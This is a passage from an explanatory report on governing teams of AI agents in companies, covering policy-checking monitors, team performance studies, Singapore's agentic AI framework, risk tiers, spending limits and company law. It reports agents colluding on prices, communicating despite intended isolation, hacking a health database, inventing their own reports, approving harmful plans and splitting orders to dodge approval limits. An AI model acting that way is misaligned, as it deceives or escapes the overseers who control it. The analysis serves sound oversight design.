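It may also have to check several actions together. Wu and Gong test only policies about data, but their definition would also cover policies about money. Suppose the kitchenware shop has £1,200 in the bank and a rule that the balance must stay above £500. The purchasing, marketing and staffing agents all look at the balance one morning, and each spends £400. One payment would leave £800, but all three leave nothing. Tracking where secrets go wouldn't catch this. The payment software would have to reserve the money for one payment before it let the next agent spend.

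### A check that follows the information

Wu and Gong's remedy, Distributed Sentinel, pairs each agent with a small program that intercepts its messages and its use of tools. In the Titan case, the research agent's program attaches a signed tag to the log entry. The tag identifies the source record and rules out external audiences. When the marketing agent tries to send its email, its program holds the email and queries the research department's program, which replies that material from that record may not leave the company. The email isn't sent. Marketing isn't told why, so the departments don't have to open their records to each other.

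The tag depends on where the information came from, so rephrasing can't remove it. But "Improved login security" would carry the tag too, even though customers would learn nothing about Titan from it. Wu and Gong accept such unnecessary blocks to avoid missing violations. In a company where agents constantly reuse each other's work, much of what marketing writes could end up restricted, so someone in research would probably need the power to clear a sentence for release.

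To test the system, Wu and Gong wrote 200 workflows for 17 agents in seven domains, including human resources, finance and engineering. In 160 of them, completing the task would break a policy, and the other 40 are legitimate tasks that look similar. Each agent's instructions contain only the policies that its own department would know. The table gives the share of the 160 risky cases that ended in a violation.

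| Model | Without Sentinel | With Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.8% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.2% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.6% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 88.1% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97.5% | 5.0% |

The check adds 106 milliseconds to each action. Working out which company records a piece of text refers to takes 90 of those milliseconds, and mistakes at this step cause most of the remaining violations. A model usually takes between half a second and two seconds to write a response, so few users would notice the delay.

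Wrongly blocked work is a larger problem. In the main test, Sentinel caught 96% of the violations, and 93% of its blocks were correct. These figures imply that it stopped about 11 of the 40 legitimate tasks. Professionals who reviewed a sample of its decisions estimated that it would block under 2% of legitimate work in practice. They may be right, because the legitimate tasks in the test were designed to resemble violations. Even at 2%, a company whose agents take 1,000 legitimate actions a week would have to sort out 20 wrong blocks a week.

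The violation rates are harder to trust. Wu and Gong also had GPT-5.4 judge single actions with no information from other departments, and it caught 74% of the violations without blocking any legitimate actions. Their own proof implies that such a judge shouldn't be able to do this reliably, so many of the scenarios must contain warning signs visible from inside one department. In one scenario, an agent copies personnel data to a personal cloud account, which a personnel agent could refuse to do under its own rules. The rates therefore partly measure how readily a model follows instructions. They may also make cautious models look safer than they are, because a model that refused every task would have a violation rate of zero, and Wu and Gong don't report how many legitimate tasks each model refused.

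The paper's figures also don't fully agree with each other. Its breakdown by type of violation implies that Opus 4.6 committed violations in 6 of 160 cases, while the total in the table implies 22. For GPT-5.4, the breakdown implies a violation rate of at most 63%, even if every case in the missing categories is counted as a violation.

The evidence is better for one group of scenarios, in which an agent infers a secret by combining facts that look harmless separately. The judge given one action at a time detected none of these, while Sentinel detected 95%.

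A small company with no secrets between its departments could skip the tags and keep one list of who owns which data, how sensitive it is and which departments may share it. Wu and Gong also wrote a program with nine fixed rules and full access to such a list, and it agreed with the correct answers in 98.5% of cases. The same people wrote the rules and the test, which helped the score.

Neither design can enforce a restriction that nobody has written down. If a supplier tells the shop's owner over the phone that a new kettle is confidential until March, someone has to add that to the agents' records before any check can use it. Sentinel also monitors only the messages that pass through its programs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside evaluator's report on a July 2026 incident, found that agents had communicated and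 acted together even though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

### When a team does better than one agent

A company might accept these risks if teams did much better work than single agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google, compared one agent with four kinds of team, all with the same tools and computing budget. In the first kind, the agents work alone and the software joins their answers at the end. In the second, a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results. In the third, the agents discuss the task as equals, and the fourth adds a coordinator to that arrangement.

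In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, written for Google, Kim and Liu (2026) described a study of 180 combinations of model, task and set-up. The revised version of the study covers 260. The models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the absolute scores are out of date. The table shows average success rates for three of the five set-ups.

| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Team without communication |
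|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Research on the web | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 28% | 35% |

Financial analysis suits a team because the work divides easily. One agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the coordinator combines their findings. In Minecraft, by contrast, each step depends on the one before. Kim and colleagues describe a team in which one agent looked up a recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third did anything necessary. Discussion between equals gave the best results for office tasks (66%) and web research (35%), but the gains were small. Across all tasks and team types, using a team changed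 results by an average of -0.3%.

Teams tended to help less when a single agent already did well. Kim and colleagues put the threshold at a single-agent success rate of about 45%, above which adding agents usually made results worse. One kind of team still improved results on the office tasks, even though a single agent already exceeded that rate. As models improve, single agents should exceed the threshold on more tasks, which would weaken the case for teams.

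Kim and colleagues also report that errors grow 17.2-fold in teams without communication and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that failures between agents cause, not the number of wrong answers. Average success was 46.6% for one agent, 46.3% for a team with a coordinator and 37.0% for a team without communication, which failed about 18% more tasks than the single agent. Having a coordinator check the pieces before joining them does seem to help, as it cut the rate at which agents left out relevant facts from between 16% and 25% to 8.3%.

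The kitchenware shop's work resembles financial analysis because its agents can look up margins, stock and contracts at the same time, but it also resembles Minecraft because its decisions about price, stock and cash depend on one another. A reasonable design would use several agents to gather the facts and one to make the linked decisions. None of the six tasks tests this design directly.

Many reported gains from teams come from unequal comparisons. A team of five agents gets at least five attempts at a question, and researchers often compare it with a single agent that gets one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies to see what happens when the single model also gets several attempts. Of 123 comparisons that a team had won against one attempt, 53 were no longer wins. In one of the studies, a model answering once was right 67.0% of the time and five agents that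 debated were right 71.5% of the time, but taking the most common of five separate answers, without debate, gave 74.7%. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) also found that one agent matched or beat five kinds of team when both had the same amount of reasoning, unless the single agent made poor use of the text it was given.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that messages between agents can add information when each agent holds a different part of it, but not when all the agents start with the same information. Suppose three agents have each seen one coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Any one or two of the tosses give no information about the answer, but all three determine it. A company's departments often hold different parts of the relevant information, as with the price cut on the blender. So teams are most useful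 in the same conditions that make context-fragmented violations possible.

Agents that hold different information also have to share it and use it properly. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for multiple-choice questions between debating agents, the agents did worse than random guessing. In *CooperBench* (2026), two programming agents that each added a feature to the same program succeeded only 25% of the time, a rate around 50% lower than that of one agent that added both. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) found that telling one agent about the other made no significant difference, and that letting the two exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss.

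Where possible, a company might do better to give all the information to one agent, which would also remove the gaps between departments. But that agent would have every department's secrets and powers, so a customer who persuaded it to comply, as the journalists persuaded Claudius, could do far more damage.

### Ethics in agent organisations

A team can lose sight of a principle as well as a fact. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with organisations of agents built on the same model, using the same 12 tasks. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main tests used Claude Opus 4.1.

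In every task, a business goal conflicted with other people's interests. In ten, an AI consultancy wrote a proposal for a client, in situations based on American enforcement cases. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which a real lender had pursued through discrimination. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

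The organisations did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. A grading model scored the ethics of the proposals from 1 to 7, using principles from the document that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average, partly because they refused more often and a refusal earned full marks. When Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, the gap fell to 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them also scored single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 against 0.38 for organisations on a scale from 0 to 1.

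The transcripts suggest two causes. First, a manager agent split each task into parts, and an agent that only searched the web or projected revenue didn't consider who might get hurt. Single agents were given the whole problem and always discussed the ethics. Second, when some agents in the consultancy raised concerns, the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent asked a colleague to approve a plan that maximised misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced program itself but approved the plan anyway. As with Seymour at Anthropic's shop, a reviewer built on the same model provided little protection.

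Changing the organisation's structure made little difference across 90 versions of the consultancy, but changing the model made more. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on the 0-to-1 scale shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 for the proposals and from 0.15 to 0.01 for the sepsis program. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, although GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in organisations.

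The exception was the news task, where the newer Claude model made single agents and organisations more careful by the same amount, so the gap between them stayed at 0.14. A company that tested only the single agent would have seen the improvement but missed that its team still recommended more false stories than the single agent did.

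## Singapore's framework and the conditions for bounded execution

A company that wants an agent team despite these failures has to decide what the team may do without asking anyone. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, offers advice on this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The digital ministry's launch statement of 22 January, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents the framework as the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, adding material on multi-agent systems and on people who approve requests too readily.

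### What Singapore asks of companies

IMDA first asks a company to limit the risks before it deploys an agent. The company estimates how likely the agent is to make a mistake, which depends partly on how complex the task is and whether the agent reads untrusted web pages. It also estimates how much harm a mistake would do, which depends on what data the agent can reach and whether anyone can reverse its actions. It then gives the agent only the tools and data the job needs. IMDA prefers software-enforced limits to prompt instructions, which an agent may stop following. If the marketing agent doesn't need payroll data, the company should remove its access as well as telling it not to read the data.

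Dayos, a Singapore software company in one of IMDA's case studies, scored each type of request to its IT department on how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check it. Its agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it works out what is wrong and proposes a fix, and an engineer decides whether to apply it. The agent has no role in the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

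IMDA holds the company and the people who oversee its agents responsible for what the agents do. Leaders decide what the agents are for and what data they may use. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, security teams look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report faults. A person should approve high-stakes or irreversible steps, such as payments and permanent deletions, and anything unusual, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median.

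The technical controls start with tests of whether the agents finish their tasks, follow policy and use the right tools. The company should repeat each test, because an agent can behave differently on the same input. It then introduces the agents gradually, logs what they do, and sets alerts that can halt them. Later changes also need review, which can be light for a small prompt edit but should be thorough for a new model.

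Users also have responsibilities, so the company has to equip them. Customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it may decide and which person to contact. Employees need training to supervise agents and enough practice at their own jobs to carry on when the agents fail. While Luna was offline, Andon Market's staff lacked only permission to sell a mug. But staff who have left ordering to agents for years may no longer know how to do it.

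Most of the framework's evidence comes from companies' descriptions of their own systems, and few of these companies report how often their agents still make mistakes. The case studies therefore show that companies can put these controls into practice, but provide much less evidence of how well the controls work.

### Legal force

Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for their agents, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. At the launch, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, said it was "too early" to settle how to assign liability for the agent itself. But The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents* reports that she also said consumer protection law applies however a company provides its service. A shop, for example, couldn't deny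 customers their rights on the grounds that an agent had made the mistake.

The government may tighten the rules. In October, after an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian health database, members of Parliament asked how well Singapore could withstand such agents. A senior minister of state replied that current guidelines and regulations already apply and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). That same week, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was considering more protection where the risks are high.

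Singapore's central bank is also developing a system that would check an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). The government hasn't decided whether to create a national registry of agents, which a member of Parliament proposed in November.

### What it says about several agents

IMDA warns that agents working together may interpret the same request differently or pursue conflicting goals. In its example, a customer support agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly while another agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. It also warns that pricing agents at different companies could settle on higher prices without being told to collude, which is close to what happened in Vending-Bench. IMDA acknowledges that researchers are still studying how far teams create new kinds of risk.

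It recommends testing the agents together as well as separately, limiting the memory they share, and having them send each other structured messages instead of free text. In Project Vend, Seymour often gave in after Claudius described a customer's difficult circumstances. A form with fields only for the item, cost and price would have left Claudius no place to describe them. It would also have excluded cases of genuine hardship, so a shop might want to send those to a person.

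Under the framework, agents also shouldn't normally be able to transfer their permissions to other agents, and a person shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Suppose the kitchenware shop's owner lets her coordinating agent spend £500, and it starts five purchasing agents. If each inherits its permission, the five can spend £2,500 between them. Under IMDA's rule, the new agents can't spend anything until someone with authority grants them a share. IMDA concedes that existing identity systems struggle with agents that create other agents.

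The framework's guidance on agent identity is weaker than it should be. IMDA wants every agent to have its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. In the toaster example, the purchasing agent's record could therefore name the coordinating agent, which approved the £600 fee, and someone would still have to find out which person answered for the coordinator. A registry that Singapore's government technology agency is building for the public sector is better because it will record the officers responsible for each agent, according to AsiaOne.

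### TrustX ARC's three tiers

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* is a method for deciding how much control an agent needs. Hannah Liu and two colleagues at the Responsible AI Institute published it in July 2026. An assessor enters the type of agent, completes a checklist on whether the system counts as an agent, and selects one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels. The assessor then scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its authority to act, the reversibility of its actions, the sensitivity of its data and the number of people it could harm. A final list of risk factors, such as handling personal data, affects which controls ARC recommends but not the agent's risk tier.

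| Tier | How an agent reaches it | Examples of recommended controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low | Every dimension scores 1 | Documentation, basic human oversight, audit logs |
| 2, medium | The highest score is 2; autonomy levels 3 and 4 can also lift a borderline case | Limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch, closer monitoring |
| 3, high | Any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at autonomy level 5 | Validation by an outside party, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators, possibly approval by the board |

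One high score is enough for tier 3 because Liu and colleagues don't want eleven harmless properties to offset a dangerous one. They also place any agent with an average score of 1.5 or more in at least tier 2. This rule never changes the result, because an agent can't average 1.5 without scoring 2 or 3 on some property, and that score already takes it out of tier 1.

Some of Liu and colleagues' illustrations have odd results. They place a system that only advises people in tier 3 because it may read regulated data, but they place an agent that makes purchases and payments in tier 2. They gave the purchasing agent a score of 1 for its authority to act, which their rubric reserves for agents that only read or advise. Full authority to execute transactions scores 3, so an agent with that power belongs in tier 3 too.

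The kitchenware shop's team would almost certainly be in tier 3, because it deals with suppliers' systems and makes decisions for the whole business. It would stay there even if the owner cut its order limit from £500 to £5. So she can use ARC to see that the team needs close supervision, but not to choose the limit.

A multi-agent system takes the tier of its riskiest agent. This is a sensible minimum, but agents can be more dangerous together than any one of them is alone, as when Wu and Gong's agents leaked a secret through steps that were each allowed. Liu and colleagues plan to cover multi-agent systems more fully in a later version.

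### Eight conditions for letting a team act

The two documents and the experience of the real shops together support eight conditions for when a company may let a team act within limits, though neither document gives a single test.

| Condition | What it requires | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Stated scope | A written list of permitted actions, which software enforces | IMDA recommends minimum access to tools and data |
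| Spending limits | A limit on each action and on the total | IMDA describes both kinds in different examples but has no general rule that combines them |
| Reversibility | Agents act alone only where someone can undo the action at an acceptable cost | IMDA wants human approval for irreversible actions; ARC scores reversibility |
| Separate identities | Each agent has its own login and permissions | IMDA |
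| Logs | A record of every action that the agents can't alter | IMDA; ARC lists audit logs even for tier 1 |
| A working stop | A switch that someone has tested, and a plan for unfinished work | ARC lists a kill switch for tier 2; IMDA adds fallback arrangements |
| A named person | Someone who answers for each agent | IMDA asks for human accountability; AsiaOne reports a minister's call for the same |
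| A measured record | Wider powers only after good results with narrower ones | IMDA recommends gradual introduction but sets no threshold |

The log should record what the software did separately from what the agents claim, which HurumoAI's memory files did not do. Stopping the agents also requires a plan for unfinished work. In the toaster example, such a plan would have restored the old price and sent the owner a list of open orders.

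In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment to check that the limits hold. The shop's owner could ask the purchasing agent to place a £501 order. If the order goes through, the software isn't enforcing the spending limit.

### A schedule of powers for a small shop

A company can turn these conditions into a schedule of powers, a document that lists what agents may do in each area. The schedule below is for the kitchenware shop, and its limits are invented. The weekly totals cover any seven consecutive days.

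| Area | Agents may act alone | Limit on the total | The owner decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | Orders up to £500 from approved suppliers | £1,200 a week | Larger orders, new suppliers, cancellation fees |
| Prices | Changes of up to 10% that she can reverse the same day | Never more than 10% from the price she last approved, and never below a 20% margin | Larger changes; products under a promotion agreement |
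| Adverts | Up to £40 a day | £200 a week | New claims about a product |
| Refunds and store credit | Up to £60 a customer | £300 a week | Larger amounts; any other promise of money |
| Staff | Draft the rota | No spending | Hiring, pay, warnings, dismissal |
| Loans and contracts | Nothing | No spending | Everything |

The limits for the three spending areas add up to £1,700 a week, but the owner also sets a shared ceiling of £1,500. The payment software reserves money from this shared budget before each payment, so two agents can't spend the same pound. In a week with many refunds, the agents have less for stock and adverts, and the team has to decide which matters more.

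Each agent has its own login, so the advertising agent can't order kettles. The owner is the named person, and her assistant can stop the agents when she is away. Every Monday the owner reads a list of the week's actions, taken from the payment and website software rather than the agents' summaries.

The shared ceiling also gives her a rough worst case. If the agents waste everything they're allowed to spend for a week before she notices, the shop loses £1,500 in cash. It could also lose some profit through bad price changes, although the margin floor prevents sales below cost. If she can't afford to lose £1,500, she needs to lower the ceiling or check more often.

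### Why a limit on each action isn't enough

Suppose a company lets an agent make purchases of up to $50 each and sets no other limit. The agent can spend $10,000 by making 200 purchases of $50, each within the rules. A faulty loop that keeps reordering the same item could cause this, even if the agent isn't dishonest.

Agents can also avoid an approval limit by splitting a large purchase. The shop's purchasing agent could buy £900 of kettles in two orders of £450 without asking the owner. Her weekly cap limits how much it can spend this way, but she might also want the software to treat all orders to one supplier on the same day as a single order.

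How the period is measured also matters. If a £1,500 weekly allowance resets at midnight on Sunday, the agents could spend £1,500 just before midnight and another £1,500 just after. Applying the limit to any seven consecutive days prevents this.

Percentage limits have the same weakness. The blender sells for £80 and costs the shop £56. Four successive 10% cuts, each within the limit, bring the price to £52.49, which is below cost. The schedule therefore measures price changes from the last price the owner approved.

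IMDA's clearest example of a limit on a total comes from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose agent prepares the monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues an authorisation that caps the whole bank transfer at base pay plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside the authorisation. If base pay came to £20,000 and the margin to £1,000, the cap alone would stop the agent from paying everyone twice but not from overpaying one person by £500. The authorisation therefore also limits expense claims.

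None of these limits would catch an action that costs the company nothing. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that, at the launch of a testing guide in October, IMDA's chief executive described an agent that exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove someone else from a waiting list. Another agent gave a buyer a seller's home address and arranged a visit without telling the seller. Only rules on conduct would cover such cases, as with the false quotes in Vending-Bench.

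### How much can one person approve?

The schedule relies on the owner to judge requests that exceed its limits. Her daily time on this is the number of actions a day, multiplied by the share that go to her and the minutes she spends on each. The table assumes three minutes a request, and its last column uses a share of 30%, which is the proportion of IT requests that need an engineer's approval at Dayos.

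| Actions a day | 5% need approval | 10% need approval | 30% need approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 requests, 6 minutes | 4 requests, 12 minutes | 12 requests, 36 minutes |
| 200 | 10 requests, 30 minutes | 20 requests, 1 hour | 60 requests, 3 hours |
| 1,000 | 50 requests, 2.5 hours | 100 requests, 5 hours | 300 requests, 15 hours |

Forty actions a day are manageable at any of these rates. At 1,000 actions a day and a 30% rate, approving the 300 requests is more than a full-time job for one person. If the owner spends an hour on them, she has 12 seconds for each and will probably approve almost everything. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent in a large operation.

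Singapore's framework suggests two measures of whether human approval still works. One is how often reviewers reject or change a request, since a low rate may mean that they approve everything. The other is how long they take, since someone who approves a page-long contract in four seconds hasn't read it.

The rejection rate is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose a good agent gets 2% of its requests wrong and a careful reviewer rejects all of those, while a worse agent gets 10% wrong and a careless reviewer catches one mistake in five. Both reviewers reject 2% of requests, but the careless one also approves another 8% that are wrong. Planting false requests, as the owner could do with OpenExecutive's advice, would show which reviewer is careless.

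In Anthropic's 2026 data, experienced Claude Code users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often. They may have moved from checking every step to watching the work. This can work well for code, because a programmer can usually undo an edit, but it is much riskier for payments, because stopping the agent a minute later doesn't return money it has already sent.

Companies can also reduce the number of approval requests. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's case studies, can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, and one approval lasts for the session. It needs approval again if a command the user has already permitted comes back in a suspicious form. Singapore's government technology agency lets some commands run without approval inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. The shop could similarly let its agents draft any number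 of orders overnight and have the owner approve the final list.

Someone also has to decide what happens when the owner doesn't answer. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default, which is right for a £3,000 order. But when a customer is waiting to buy a mug at its marked price, the sale should go ahead by default.

### When to widen the limits

Singapore's technology agency, for example, introduced coding agents gradually. In October 2025 it gave them only to its own developers, with no connections to outside tools, and kept them away from critical systems. It used this first stage to build monitoring and test its safeguards, and has since begun to extend the agents to other public bodies. IMDA doesn't report what results the agency required before extending them.

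The shop's owner would have to choose a number herself. If the purchasing agent places 30 orders without a serious mistake, its true error rate could still be close to 10%. After 300 such orders, which take seven months at ten a week, she can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. She may never make 300 hiring decisions, so such a record could hardly justify letting agents hire alone.

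A good record is also evidence only about similar decisions. Three hundred £50 orders show little about how an agent would handle a £5,000 one, and polite customers don't test it as the Wall Street Journal's staff did. IMDA treats a model update as a reason for a full review. Claudius ran on three models in 2025, so a shop that restarted its count with each new model would rarely reach 300. The shop could instead replay the old decisions with the new model and examine any that come out differently.

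Singapore's new testing guide recommends examining every action an agent takes during a task as well as the final result, AsiaOne reports. The gym agent would have passed a test that checked only whether its user got a place. Some companies will want outside help with testing, and Singapore has accredited five firms to test AI systems, each for particular kinds of work. Firms like these could also do the outside testing that Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates would need.

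### Do limits remove the benefit?

An executive team is supposed to act quickly across a whole company. Critics of limits can fairly argue that a team that has to ask about every important decision is little more than an expensive copilot. Fixed limits also can't account for unexpected opportunities. If a supplier offers the shop £6,000 worth of kettles for £3,000, but only until five o'clock, and the owner is on a flight, the purchasing agent can't accept.

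Liu and colleagues consider a similar objection to ARC, that automatic placement in the top tier could discourage useful products. Their example is ambient voice technology in Britain's National Health Service, which they credit with large gains in efficiency despite its high-risk features. They reply that strict governance produces better innovation in the long run, because developers who learn about a risk early can build protection against it. This may be true, but a long-run benefit doesn't help the shop get its kettles by five o'clock, and they offer no evidence for the claim.

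A better reply begins with the limit's cost. Suppose offers like this gain the shop £1,500 nine times in ten and lose it the full £3,000 one time in ten. Blocking such an offer then costs the shop £1,050 on average. But if the shop has only £3,000 in the bank, accepting would mean a one-in-ten chance of running out of money. A company with £100,000 could absorb the loss, so it should set a higher limit.

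Most decisions are also much smaller than this one. At Dayos, the agent closes 60% of requests without an engineer, and even when it needs approval, it has already diagnosed the problem. The shop's agents could reorder stock, adjust adverts and refund a broken kettle many times a week without involving the owner. Her limits would remove little of that benefit, and she could raise them in areas where the agents had a good record and the shop could afford their mistakes.

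## Company and employment law: which decisions need a human

The owner of the kitchenware shop can choose her own spending limits, but she can't give software every power she has. Company law reserves some positions for people, and new employment laws require a person to check certain decisions about workers. Both kinds of law affect Skyfall AI, a start-up that buys small companies and puts a team of AI agents in charge of them.

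### Skyfall's AI chief executive

In July 2026 Skyfall announced that it would spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), its AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. People would only sign the purchase documents, set up the bank accounts and file the taxes. Skyfall hoped to double the business's revenue within six months. Skyfall's chief executive, Sam Pasupalak, said in BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026) that any staff of the first company it bought would get a "generous departure package".

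By 9 November, Skyfall had bought three businesses. Steve, the system that runs them, had been in charge of two for just over two months and of the third for a week. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports mixed early results. One business has increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, while another earns 3% less than when Skyfall bought it. In its launch release, Skyfall AI describes the second business more favourably, as having stabilised after five years of decline. It measures the first business's growth over a quarter, but Steve may have run that business for less time than that. Skyfall also gives percentages instead of amounts, so a few new customers could explain much of the growth.

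If Skyfall's description is accurate, Steve passes all four tests. It has specialist agents for functions such as growth and engineering, and an orchestrator that settles disputes between them. Steve gave the orchestrator this job after two agents kept passing a website update back and forth. One of them lacked the access to make the update.

A "policy engine" checks each action against a list of rules before the action runs. It then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, holds it for approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner could let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 and require approval for larger ones. The list includes both the owner's rules and rules the system has learned, so a buyer would want to confirm that a learned rule can't override one of the owner's.

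Skyfall calls Steve "the world's first AI CEO", although PYMNTS notes that the Chinese gaming company NetDragon Websoft had already made a virtual executive called Tang Yu its rotating chief executive. Steve's title gives it no legal power. Skyfall owns the businesses, and the people who run Skyfall can change Steve's permissions, replace it or sell the businesses.

Skyfall's technology chief, Kaheer Suleman, has said that people "should always remain responsible in some capacity". UNLEASH (2026), a human resources publication, asks what capacity he means, and objects that a person would bear the consequences of the machine's decisions. The November version partly answers this, because the owner now sets the goals and approves the most important decisions. But the release also invites founders to have their products run "100% autonomously", and that description would be untrue if the owner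 really kept control of the important decisions.

### What a board can hand over

Section 141(b) of the Delaware General Corporation Law requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, meaning a human being. In the United Kingdom, section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a company to have at least one director who is a natural person. The other directors can be companies, but an AI system is neither a company nor a human being, so it can't be one of them either. Many small American businesses are limited liability companies (LLCs) instead of corporations. Delaware lets another company manage an LLC, but the manager still has to be a person or entity that the law recognises.

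Directors are responsible for the company as a whole. Officers, such as the chief executive and the finance chief, run it day to day with powers that the board or the company's rules give them. Delaware largely lets each company decide its officers' titles and duties, so a board could let Steve do nearly all of a chief executive's work. Legally, Steve would be a tool the company uses, and a person would have to hold any office the law requires.

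One such requirement is that the chief executive and finance chief of any company listed on an American stock market must certify that each financial report contains no untrue statement of a material fact. Fortune (2023) asked whether regulators would ever let an AI sign. Present law almost certainly does not allow it, since an officer who knowingly signs a false certificate can go to prison. This does not matter to Skyfall yet, because the businesses it is buying are far too small.

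A board can leave most ordinary decisions to others. Under Delaware's statute, the business is managed "by or under the direction of" the board, so officers can set prices or buy stock, and can use software to do so. The directors themselves still have to approve mergers and dividends. If the kitchenware shop's owner were the sole director of a British company, she could let her agents place £500 orders, but she would remain responsible for how the company was managed.

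She would also have to supervise them. In 1999, after one trader's hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank, an English court held that directors who delegate a task must still supervise the people who carry it out. Delaware's duty of oversight is narrower. Under the *Caremark* line of cases, directors are liable if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting serious problems, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore it. Losing money on a price cut would not by itself breach that duty.

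In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court applied the duty to Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people. It let shareholders' claims proceed because they alleged that the board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety. A board that let agents negotiate with competitors and had no process for monitoring price-fixing might face a similar claim. The agents' own reports would be a poor defence, because agents can invent them, as HurumoAI's did.

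Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. The statute refers to experts as persons, so it is unclear whether an AI's analysis counts. A cautious board would have an officer check and present the analysis, which would bring it under the protection for officers' reports.

### Who answers for an agent's promises?

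In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under their control. An AI system has no legal personality, so it can't agree to this, owe a duty of loyalty, or own money to pay damages. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, a summary of case law that courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

The program can still bind its user to a contract. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets two programs form a contract even if no one reviewed what they did. Suppose a fault in the kitchenware shop's software lets the purchasing agent order £900 of kettles despite its £500 limit, and the supplier had no reason to know about the limit. The owner would probably have to pay.

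She would have a better argument if the price were absurd and the supplier knew it was a mistake. Singapore's highest court considered this in 2020, in a dispute between Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the trading firm B2C2. Trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the program and refused to treat the trades as void for mistake. This approach would be harder to apply to an AI agent that works out its own offers, because no programmer chose the price.

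Companies have also tried to deny responsibility for what their software tells customers. IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business* recounts how an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information, but in 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The decision binds only Moffatt and Air Canada, but it follows the ordinary principle that a business is responsible for the tools it uses.

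The company may not be able to pass the cost on to the developer. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major AI provider whose terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The same article covers the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026. If Congress passes it, both developers and businesses that use agents could face civil and criminal liability when an agent hacks something. The two companies can agree by contract which of them pays a bill, but that usually can't protect either from prosecution.

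### California's law on dismissal

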